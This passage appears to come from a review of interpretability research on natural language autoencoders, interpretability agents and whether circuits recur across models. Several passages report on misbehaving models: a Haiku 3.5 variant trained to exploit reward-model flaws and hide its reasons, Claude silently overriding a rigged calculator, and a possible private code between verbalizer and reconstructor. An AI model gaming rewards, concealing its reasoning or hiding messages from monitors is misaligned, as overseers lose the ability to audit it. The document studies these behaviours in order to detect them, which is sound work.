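In May 2026 Anthropic introduced an assistant that needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first, called the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. This is the same idea as an SAE, but with English text in place of the list of features. The loss is the average of

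‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the real activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that led to a better reconstruction.

The team measures progress by the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Both copies first learn from summaries of texts written by another AI model, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes several times as much training as the one before.

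The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer could in principle develop a private code with the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions contain many false details, and longer training didn't reduce them. The team therefore trusts general themes, and claims that recur across several tokens, more than any single statement.

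Anthropic used the method to study Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka, which suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. An oracle might have confirmed the model's inference if asked about Russian, but nobody would have had a reason to ask. An unprompted mention of Russian is also better evidence, because the wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer.

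In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The team checked this with an attribution graph. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while Claude read the problem, and this feature outweighed the calculator's result. The methods work well together here because the descriptions are quick to read and the graph provides a causal test.

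Researchers can reuse the text and summaries when they run the method on a new model, as Anthropic did when it used the same training data for three Claude models. They have to collect new activations, retrain both copies of the model and choose how strongly to insert the activation into the verbalizer. They also have to choose a layer, which can determine whether the method works. In a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal, an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network revealed the goal, but one trained two-thirds of the way through didn't. The researchers could choose a good layer because earlier work had located the relevant feature. On a new model, they would have to guess or train autoencoders at several layers.

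*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a later version of the method that partly avoids this choice. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer the activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once, along with a summary of earlier positions in the text. In a short final phase of training, they also rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The new version did better on most of their tests. But when they applied the reward for truth throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

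Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstructions don't always come with more useful descriptions. All their test scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The verbalizer has limited space, so it may leave out facts that an investigator wants and include others that improve the reconstruction more.

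### Agents that choose the experiments

Each of these methods still leaves a person to decide which feature to examine or which activation to describe. AI agents now make some of these decisions. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system called InterpAgent that starts from a request in plain English, such as to find features related to Spanish. It works in two stages:

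1. One agent writes prompts that do and don't involve Spanish, runs them through the model, and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active on the Spanish ones. An AI judge then discards most of the candidates.
2. A second agent proposes explanations of a feature. For each one, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, checks what happens, and revises the explanation to fix its weakest points.

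In one case, an ordinary label described a feature as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology, but the agent found that it responded to informal French. In another, several unrelated explanations fit about equally well, and the agent reported this instead of choosing one.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also compared the revised explanations with the same AI model's first attempt. A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence that revising helps, because the system made up to four revisions of each explanation. With four revisions, if all five versions were equally good, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The agent could also see the scores while it was revising. The French example is better evidence.

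InterpAgent can reuse its instructions and tests on a new model, but it needs a set of features to search. In most of the experiments, these came from existing SAEs for Gemma 2, so running it the same way on a model without SAEs would require training some first. The system can also search ordinary neurons, as it did in weight-sparse transformers, which would avoid the need for SAEs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the more open task of investigating the version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Haiku's training had included an invented academic paper about flaws in reward models, which are AI systems that score a model's answers during training. Haiku had learned to exploit these supposed flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so.

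The agent could talk to Haiku and use the natural language autoencoder. In a typical successful investigation, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of Haiku's activations until it found a mention of known reward-model biases. It then wrote a report without further human help. Agents with this tool could find the underlying cause without seeing any of Haiku's training data, but the tool didn't help them find many more of the individual habits, such as the chocolate. SAEs that the team had trained on similar general text didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them. People still had to build the tools, tell the agent what to look for, and decide what counted as success.

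### What a rerun costs

Published figures for the compute used to train a single SAE vary widely, partly because researchers train on different amounts of text. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports short runs on small models, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes runs on 30 times as much text. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) gives figures for two models of similar size, using the same text and the same number of features per activation. The SAE for the second model still took three times as many hours to train, so an estimate based on an earlier model can be badly wrong. The A100, H100 and H200 are successive Nvidia chips for AI.

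| What researchers trained | Model | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE, 50 million tokens | Pythia 160M or Gemma 2 2B | 13 minutes on one H100 | *Aligned Training* |
| One SAE, 1.5 billion tokens | A language model | 12 H100-hours | *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* |
| One SAE, 80 GB of text | Qwen3-1.7B | 116 A100-hours | *Teach the Way It Thinks* |
| One SAE, 80 GB of text | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 A100-hours | *Teach the Way It Thinks* |
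| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 H100-hours | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Activation oracle | Llama 3.3 70B | 90 H200-hours | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Natural language autoencoder, reinforcement learning only | Gemma 3 27B | 576 H100-hours | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |

None of these runs is expensive by the standards of AI development. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B would cost about $1,700. Covering a whole model costs more. The 400 SAEs in the original *Gemma Scope* took more than a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Storage is less of a problem. The SAEs in *DLM-Scope* are about 450 to 510 megabytes each, so the usual set of 36 for one model fits in less than 20 gigabytes.

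For natural language autoencoders, using the method can take more compute than training it. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of explanation, and the transcripts in real audits are often longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore have to choose which parts to read.

Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over as many as 256 tokens before describing them, which would reduce 10,000 descriptions to about 40. Averaging helped catch a model inventing a result, because the signs of invention were spread over a whole passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because those showed up mostly at a single token.

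Researchers may also have to replace the tests. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether their descriptions of a model's activations could reveal facts that the model has picked up but can't report, such as a writer's native language. Qwen3-8B was a good subject because it identified the language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. But Claude Opus 4.8 does much better than Qwen from the essay alone, so the same test would provide little evidence about whether the method can uncover hidden knowledge in Opus. Anyone who reruns the method on a model that capable will have to find something else that the model knows but can't report.

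## Whether features and circuits recur across seeds, sizes and stages of training

A catalogue of features and circuits could save some of the work of rerunning an analysis on each new model if its entries recurred across models. They should recur most often among models that share an architecture and training data and differ only in size, length of training, or random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and often the order of the data. A finding that doesn't carry over between models this similar is unlikely to carry over to a new architecture or a new kind of training.

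### What counts as the same circuit

Researchers first have to decide what would make two circuits the same. They can't match heads by number, because the numbering is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows an answer from neurophysiology, where no two animals have identical circuits but researchers still compare types of cell. He proposes five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

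- **Functional:** they do the same job. For example, both models have heads that copy the indirect object.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training. For example, both models acquire induction heads after about 2 billion tokens.
- **Positional:** they are in a similar place. For example, the heads sit about halfway through the layers of both models.
- **Relational:** they connect to other parts in the same way. For example, the induction heads in both models use information from a head that attends to the previous token.
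- **Configurational:** they have the same geometry. For example, the heads' weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights.

Trott considers only the functional kind necessary. The others make a match more convincing, and a mismatch can be informative if researchers can link it to another difference between the models. By this standard, induction heads are the best current example, since earlier studies support all but the configurational kind. Trott suggests that they recur because tracking earlier tokens directly helps predict the next one.

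### Similar timing, different places

Trott tested timing and position on an even simpler part, the heads that attend to the previous token. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), which makes 36 models, and tested each at 16 checkpoints. The models read ten English stories, and each head received a score:

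score = average of A(i, i − 1) over all tokens i after the first

Here A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

In all four sizes, the best head's score began to climb at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed faster and reached a higher peak. A single curve fitted to every model accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores. The average correlation between two models' scores over training was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The shared starting point is better evidence of consistent timing than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated.

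The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and positions showed little agreement across model sizes. Trott concludes that the heads appear at a predictable time in training but not in a predictable place in the model.

Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what the models use them for. Most of the checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, so the results are much better evidence of when the heads form than of what happens to them afterwards. There is some evidence of similar timing for a less basic ability. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), heads that seem to help with ambiguous words appeared at similar times in two Pythia models, one about 30 times larger than the other.

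### The same procedure with changing parts

In an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through the rest of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They used four simple tasks, including Wang and colleagues' indirect-object task and a "greater-than" task, in which the model has to predict a later end year for a war that began in 1732. At each checkpoint, they used a refined form of attribution patching to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

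The types of attention head used in these tasks formed at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues think this may be because models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and all Pythia models train on the same data. If so, the timing depends partly on Pythia's data, and models trained on a different mixture of text might form the same heads in a different order.

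Individual heads did not always keep the same function, so a record of what each head does could be wrong later in the same training run. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head (which raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday") lost that role while a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady through these changes.

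Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the procedure had changed along with the heads. For indirect objects, they measured how much each step depended on the heads meant to carry it out, compared with all the heads that could affect that step. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed stable after the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the main procedure lasted. However, at a score of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads outside the description, and those could have changed undetected.

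The models also differed in smaller ways. The 160-million-parameter model did the task without duplicate token heads, which the larger ones used. In GPT-2 Small, heads that suppress repeated words made the correct answer less likely, but in Pythia the same type of head helped by suppressing the wrong name. A catalogue entry for these heads could describe what they do to repeated words, but a single claim about whether they help would be wrong for one of the models.

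Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Their circuits also tended to keep the same components for longer during training. That stability should make them easier to catalogue, though their size should make it harder. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of solutions.

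### Location is inherited

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) found that the starting weights of a small transformer's layers did not determine where induction heads formed. They trained the 144-head model three times with the same random starting weights in its layers, but each time changed the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the starting values that represent the tokens, and the order of the data. Twelve heads became induction heads, each in only one of the three models.

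The result was very different when the layers had already been trained on 100 million words of English. Fittschen and colleagues reset everything tied to the old vocabulary and again trained three models. This time the average overlap between two models' induction heads was 0.83, where 0 means no heads in common and 1 means identical sets. The induction heads that all three models shared were exactly the ones that had formed in the first stage. Researchers who locate a mechanism in one model can therefore expect to find it in the same place after further training from the same weights, at least for a while. Fittschen and colleagues trained on a tiny fraction of the 300 billion tokens in Tigges and colleagues' study, so heads had much less time to change function.

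They also showed that a new model needs little of the original circuit to get most of the large head start that earlier English training gave. They moved only the first layer and six heads of the induction circuit into an otherwise random model, which had 79% of that advantage after 30 million words. They then wrote the circuit by hand, using a few measured statistics but none of the trained weights. The model with the handmade circuit reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 70.5, compared with 70.9 with all the trained layers and 88.4 with a random start.

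This is much like the test in which Olah and colleagues set the weights of curve detectors by hand. It is the strongest evidence here for cataloguing procedures, because the description was complete enough to build a working part in a model that had never had one. The benefit was temporary, though, because models that started from random weights soon formed their own induction heads.

### Middle layers vary most

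Induction heads could be unusually easy cases. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked at every head, without choosing a task. They trained 26 small transformer designs, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged the similarity over the copies. In one eight-layer design, heads in the first layer scored 1.0, a perfect match, but the average fell to about 0.70 in layer 5.

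The fall in similarity is more informative than the score. Attention weights are never negative, so even two unrelated heads will have some similarity, and taking the best match raises it further. A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads have the same function. But the middle layers were consistently the least stable in the deeper designs, and similarity dropped further with longer prompts. In later layers, there was also a weak tendency for switching off a less stable head to do more damage. That would be bad for a catalogue of heads, although the correlations were small and noisy.

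Developers may be able to make their models more alike. When Bali and colleagues switched to AdamW, a training algorithm that discourages large weights more effectively, the heads in deeper models became much more consistent and performance barely changed. The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every design. Different sets of heads seem able to contribute to similar overall activations.

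Some variation between seeds probably reflects differences in what the models have learned, not only in how they compute it. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models with different seeds disagreed about the next token. Their predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. They later slowly converged again, faster in larger models, but the small models never reconverged. Common words and grammatical words such as "the" converged more reliably than rare ones. Researchers shouldn't expect two models to share a complete mechanism for something they predict differently, which may be one reason studies of very small models underestimate how much features and circuits recur.

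### A circuit can recur without explaining the task

Before comparing a circuit between models, researchers need to know that it describes how one model does the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks ranging from addition to science questions. For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, keeping the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and once with individual neurons.

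Whole components were consistent across examples. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components in a single example's circuit, but only 3.9% of the neurons.

The order reversed, with neurons ahead of components, when Li and Subramani tested whether circuits were specific to their tasks. They switched off a task's own circuit, measured the drop in accuracy, and subtracted the average drop on the same task when they switched off other tasks' circuits. The difference was 29.4 percentage points for neurons but only 0.7 for components, so removing another task's component circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. In one of the models, SAE features behaved like neurons, with high specificity and low consistency.

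Component circuits for different tasks overlap because they share many general-purpose components. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of which were MLPs. Addition was an exception, since removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy at addition but only 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

These results make some apparent matches between models weaker evidence that circuits recur. Two models' circuits for identifying indirect objects could share most of their components simply because both models need the same early MLPs for every task. To rule this out, researchers should check that the two circuits resemble each other more than they resemble the circuits for unrelated tasks. Tigges and colleagues' main result is less vulnerable to this problem because they tested whether particular heads did particular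 jobs, rather than relying only on a list of the circuit's components.

Li and Subramani also repeated their search with a second attribution method. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. A comparison between two models is informative only if researchers use the same method on both, and even then a match may partly reflect the method's biases. In a separate test of saved copies of OLMo-2-1B, another open model, components were most consistent across examples within the first 32 billion tokens and less consistent afterwards, so a circuit found early in training may describe fewer examples as training continues.

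### The choice of examples

The circuit found for a task can also depend on the examples used to define the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each sentence in the indirect-object task and found that the circuits grouped by sentence format. Wang and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 Small may therefore combine several related circuits. Two research groups that use different proportions of each format could find different circuits even in the same model.

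Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, proposed a remedy in February. They repeat the search 1,000 times, each time deleting a random selection of the examples. A part belongs to the final circuit only if it appears in a very high share of the searches. They proved that, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude parts will stay the same after up to *r* additions, deletions or replacements in the set of examples, where

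r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

In this formula, p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of searches that must agree. With the settings Anani and colleagues used for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Guarantees that cover more changes need large sets of examples. The largest they report covers 59 changes, and by the formula it requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each search.

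On GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones with 58% fewer connections on the indirect-object task, 38% fewer on a harder version of that task, and 75% fewer on the greater-than task. A catalogue would have listed the unnecessary connections as part of the mechanism, and not finding them later in another model would have looked like evidence against universality.

Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits in an image classifier transfer much better to unfamiliar pictures. On one set of difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 60% to 94%. That result calls for caution because the whole classifier scored only 7%, and the circuit for each class was tested only on pictures of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The results on language tasks are more convincing. The guarantee also applies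 to one model at a time, so it can show that a circuit doesn't depend on a few examples, but not that a model trained from a different seed will have it.

### How many neurons match

Researchers can also look for matching neurons across models without identifying circuits. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning that counterparts in other models consistently responded to the same inputs. Those neurons usually had clear interpretations.

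Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through training. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in another. To account for chance, they subtracted the best correlation they found after scrambling the second model's neurons with a random rotation. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three-quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. Three-quarters of the way through training, it was 11.33% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cutoff of 0.6.

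Nandan and colleagues, who studied only small models, found that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. If this holds up, a catalogue of 5% of the neurons would cover most of what matters to the predictions. But it would be surprising if the rest contributed so little in models of this size, so the result is worth checking with another way of disabling neurons.

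### How many learned features match

Counting SAE features is harder, because two dictionaries can differ even when they describe the same model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained dictionaries, changing only the seed. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match after retraining, compared with 87.0% with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768. So if two large dictionaries from different models match on half their features, the models could be as similar as this method can show.

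Making the dictionary bigger doesn't seem to help much. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that reappeared with another seed. A dictionary of a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the layer's 20,480 units if positive and negative activations of each neuron count separately. In most of the dictionaries, more than half of the stable features were essentially individual neurons. This supports Cammarata's view that researchers should look at the neurons first, though the evidence covers only one layer of one model.

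*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that individual features often fail to reappear because dictionaries divide the same region of the activations in different ways. If so, a catalogue could list the regions that recur and treat the features within them as provisional.

A high match rate between models' features can also be misleading. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared nine copies of Pythia-70m with different seeds. By a common measure, which checks whether the SAEs' dictionaries contain similar directions, 98% of the features matched. But one copy's SAE reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing the average would. The rotation between the copies caused this, since correcting for it with a single batch of activations brought the reconstruction almost back to normal. The result still needs testing on large models.

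*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to match features afterwards by training one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a feature can have a different direction in each. For half of training, the four models together determine which features are active for a piece of text. For the other half, one model chosen at random determines this alone, which trains each encoder to find the shared features on its own.

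The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate SAEs did. When features were selected from each model's activations alone, the correlation between models in feature strength was 1.8 times as high for the shared features as for features from separate SAEs that researchers had matched afterwards. Part of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards each model's features for reconstructing the other models' activations. The experiment shows that one set of features can describe all four models well, but not that researchers would have found the same set by studying each model separately.

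Reusing a feature dictionary across models may save a lot of work. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary, trained only an encoder and decoder to attach each new model, and kept the existing feature descriptions. A lab could then label its features once instead of relabelling millions of them for every release. But a frozen dictionary has no entry for features that only the new model has, so the lab would still need a way to look for them.

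### What a catalogue should list

Among models built by the same recipe, findings about procedures hold up best. For example, the three-step procedure for identifying indirect objects held across several sizes of Pythia and through most of training. Findings about the order and timing of simple mechanisms also hold, at least when the training data are the same. Findings that a particular head or neuron does a particular job mostly don't carry over, unless one model inherited its weights from the other. Learned features fall in between, because many seem to have counterparts in other models, but researchers have to match them up before they can use them.

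How often findings recur affects whether a catalogue of them saves work. By the earlier calculation, if only 5.7% of neurons have counterparts in a new model, checking for one has to take less than 5.7% of the work of a full study. Checking for a procedure can take much more work and still be worthwhile, but the catalogue entry needs to include a test, such as the repeated random tokens that reveal induction heads. Without a test, a researcher would have to search the new model from the beginning.

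Trott considers the objection that automated methods will make this work unnecessary by letting researchers find the circuits in each new model quickly. He replies that people will still need to describe how models resemble each other to make sense of thousands of automated results. A more practical reason for the work is that researchers need something to check an automated search's answers against, since two attribution methods can disagree badly about the same model. A procedure that has recurred in many models is a good candidate.

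The evidence for recurrence comes mainly from mechanisms that researchers chose because small models were likely to have them. It is probably weaker for abilities that models have only just acquired. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which models near the point of acquiring an ability split into groups depending on their seeds, and these groups generalized differently and used different internal mechanisms. People who monitor a new model for dangerous abilities will often be looking at this stage, when a mechanism found in one training run may be missing from another.

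## Whether findings survive new training methods and architectures

Developers don't always keep to the same training recipe. They convert finished models to a new way of generating text, replace attention with something cheaper, or train models to reason. After a change like this, one of three things can happen to a circuit that researchers have already described:

- The mechanism persists. The same components do the same job, perhaps more strongly or weakly than before, so the catalogue entry is still right, including the location.
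- The function persists but moves to other components. The entry describes the right procedure, but researchers have to find it again.
- A different mechanism replaces it. The entry is wrong.

### From predicting the next word to filling in blanks

Masked diffusion models fill in blanks over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Training one from scratch is expensive, so developers sometimes convert an ordinary model by training it further. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two converted models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with their respective originals, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

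A model can do two of the four tasks tested, the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, using only the text before the answer. The other two depend on the whole text. In Countdown, the model has to combine numbers such as 4, 6 and 8 to make 24, so its first step has to suit the final total. In the infilling task, the model has to supply a missing phrase that fits the words on both sides.

For each task and pair of models, Kong and colleagues chose 500 examples that both models got right. They scored the connections in each model with a refined form of attribution patching and kept the top 1,000. They then measured how many connections the two models shared and how deep in the network the important components were:

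average layer = Σ (l × A_l) / Σ A_l

Here A_l is the total attribution score of the components in layer l. The overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number in either set. For example, an overlap of 0.193 means the models share about 324 of each model's 1,000 connections.

| Task | Models | Shared connections, out of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
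| Indirect objects | Qwen to Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect objects | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen to Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen to Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen to Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

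The circuit for indirect objects partly persisted. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92.4%, so the inherited connections still mattered. But the individual components had become less specialized. In Qwen, the outputs of some important heads pointed clearly towards names such as "Dan" and "Ben". In Dream, the most important components pointed towards words such as "Browser" and "Kremlin", and the evidence for the right name was spread more thinly over many components, so a catalogue entry for name movers would fit Dream only loosely.

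The computation for Countdown changed most, with Dream keeping almost none of Qwen's important connections and relying on the first few layers instead of the middle of the network. When Kong and colleagues disabled selected parts of those early layers, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%, while disabling random or later parts left it at 89.4%. The size of this drop is hard to interpret, because Dream solved only 47.7% of the full set of problems. The study also doesn't work out what procedure either model follows, so it is unclear whether the old procedure moved or a new one replaced it. Either way, a list of Qwen's Countdown components would be nearly useless for Dream.

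The overlap figures depend on the kind of corrupted sentence used. A harder kind roughly doubled the overlap between Qwen and Dream on indirect objects, from 0.193 to 0.390. Dream also kept more of Qwen's connections for infilling than for indirect objects, so overlap alone doesn't separate the two kinds of task. The shift in depth separates them better, though its size is uncertain for infilling, where it was about ten layers when Dream filled the blanks in three rounds but only about three with two or four rounds.

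The converted models did better than the originals at Countdown and infilling, and worse at the other two tasks. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 23.6% in Qwen to 47.7% in Dream. The largest shifts in depth therefore came on the tasks where the models had improved. This fits the view that greater capability brings reorganization, but four tasks are far too few to establish it, especially since the conversion changed the training data, the objective and the way the model generates text at once.

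### Transformers and state-space models

A state-space model, such as Mamba, replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates after every token. This takes less compute for long texts, but these models are worse at looking up details from earlier in the text. Induction heads and name movers are both attention heads, so a model without attention is a demanding test of whether a catalogue of such components carries over to new architectures.

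In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on a lookup task. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer "3". To find out how each model did this, they changed the first "C", which made the answer wrong. They then restored the original activations at one position, between the first and second layers, and checked whether the right answer returned.

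In the largest transformer, restoring the activations at the "3" brought the probability of the right answer back to 100%. Induction predicts this, because the first layer records at each token the token before it. In the largest Mamba model, restoring the same position gave only 5.4%, but restoring the final "C" gave 90.3%, the model's normal level. Mamba had already looked up the answer in its first layer. It relied on a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and couldn't learn the task when Arora and colleagues removed this component.

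In Mamba, a different mechanism replaces induction heads at the level of layers and components, so the usual description of induction heads would be false for it. A vaguer description, that the model links neighbouring tokens and then looks up the link, would still be true but would help researchers less in finding the mechanism. The architecture doesn't fully determine which mechanism a model learns, though. On a harder lookup task where the paired items needn't be neighbours, Mamba without short convolutions learned a two-layer procedure much like the transformer's.

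Larger models trained on ordinary text look more alike. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied how models choose a letter in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, a "gather" head collects the text of each option into the last token of its line. An "aggregate" head in the next layer then compares these summaries and retrieves the right one. In a version of Llama cut down to the parts needed for the test, removing either head reduced accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level expected from random guessing.

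Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that doesn't derive from Llama. They could look for "heads" there because the way a Mamba layer mixes tokens can be written as a table of weights, like attention. To test the match, they restricted each suspected head to gathering or aggregating, and the model's accuracy stayed the same. The function had persisted in different, weaker components. A single aggregate head gave the cut-down Llama 98% of its full score, while Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

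This seems to contradict the result for small models. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the set-up: Arora's team trained models of at most three layers on artificial tasks. If that explanation is right, toy models can exaggerate how much a new architecture changes, and researchers should be slow to delete a catalogue entry because of a toy-model result. The tasks also differed, so both results could be correct.

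In hybrid models, which combine many state-space layers with a few attention layers, retrieval depends on the attention layers. When Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in one hybrid, Zamba2-7B, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on tests that need little retrieval stayed around 70%. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) found an even sharper division between the two kinds of layers in RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Without attention, these hybrids couldn't retrieve anything from the text, and the state-space layers did not compensate.

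Engineers have already used this finding to design models. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes converting a transformer into a hybrid by ranking its attention heads on a retrieval test and replacing all but the top 2%. Earlier methods had to keep 25% to 50% of the heads to perform as well. This is a good example of a catalogue saving work when the architecture changes, because engineers could reuse both the claim that a few heads do most of the retrieval and a test for finding them.

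Smaller changes to the architecture can also move a mechanism. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a small model with multi-head latent attention, a variant of attention that compresses what the model stores about each token. The usual test still found the model's five induction heads, but all of them were in the same layer, while standard transformers usually have them in several. The paper suggests that the compression caused this difference, which is hard to know from only one model.

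The tools carried over more completely than the findings. Arora's team used the same intervention on all seven architectures, though they had to load Mamba's weights into a simpler implementation to intervene inside a layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that several methods designed for transformers also work on recurrent models, and that researchers have located where Mamba recalls facts. This favours betting on methods, at least simple ones. Swapping activations requires only that a model has activations, whereas an SAE also relies on assumptions about how the model represents concepts.

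### Following a circuit through post-training

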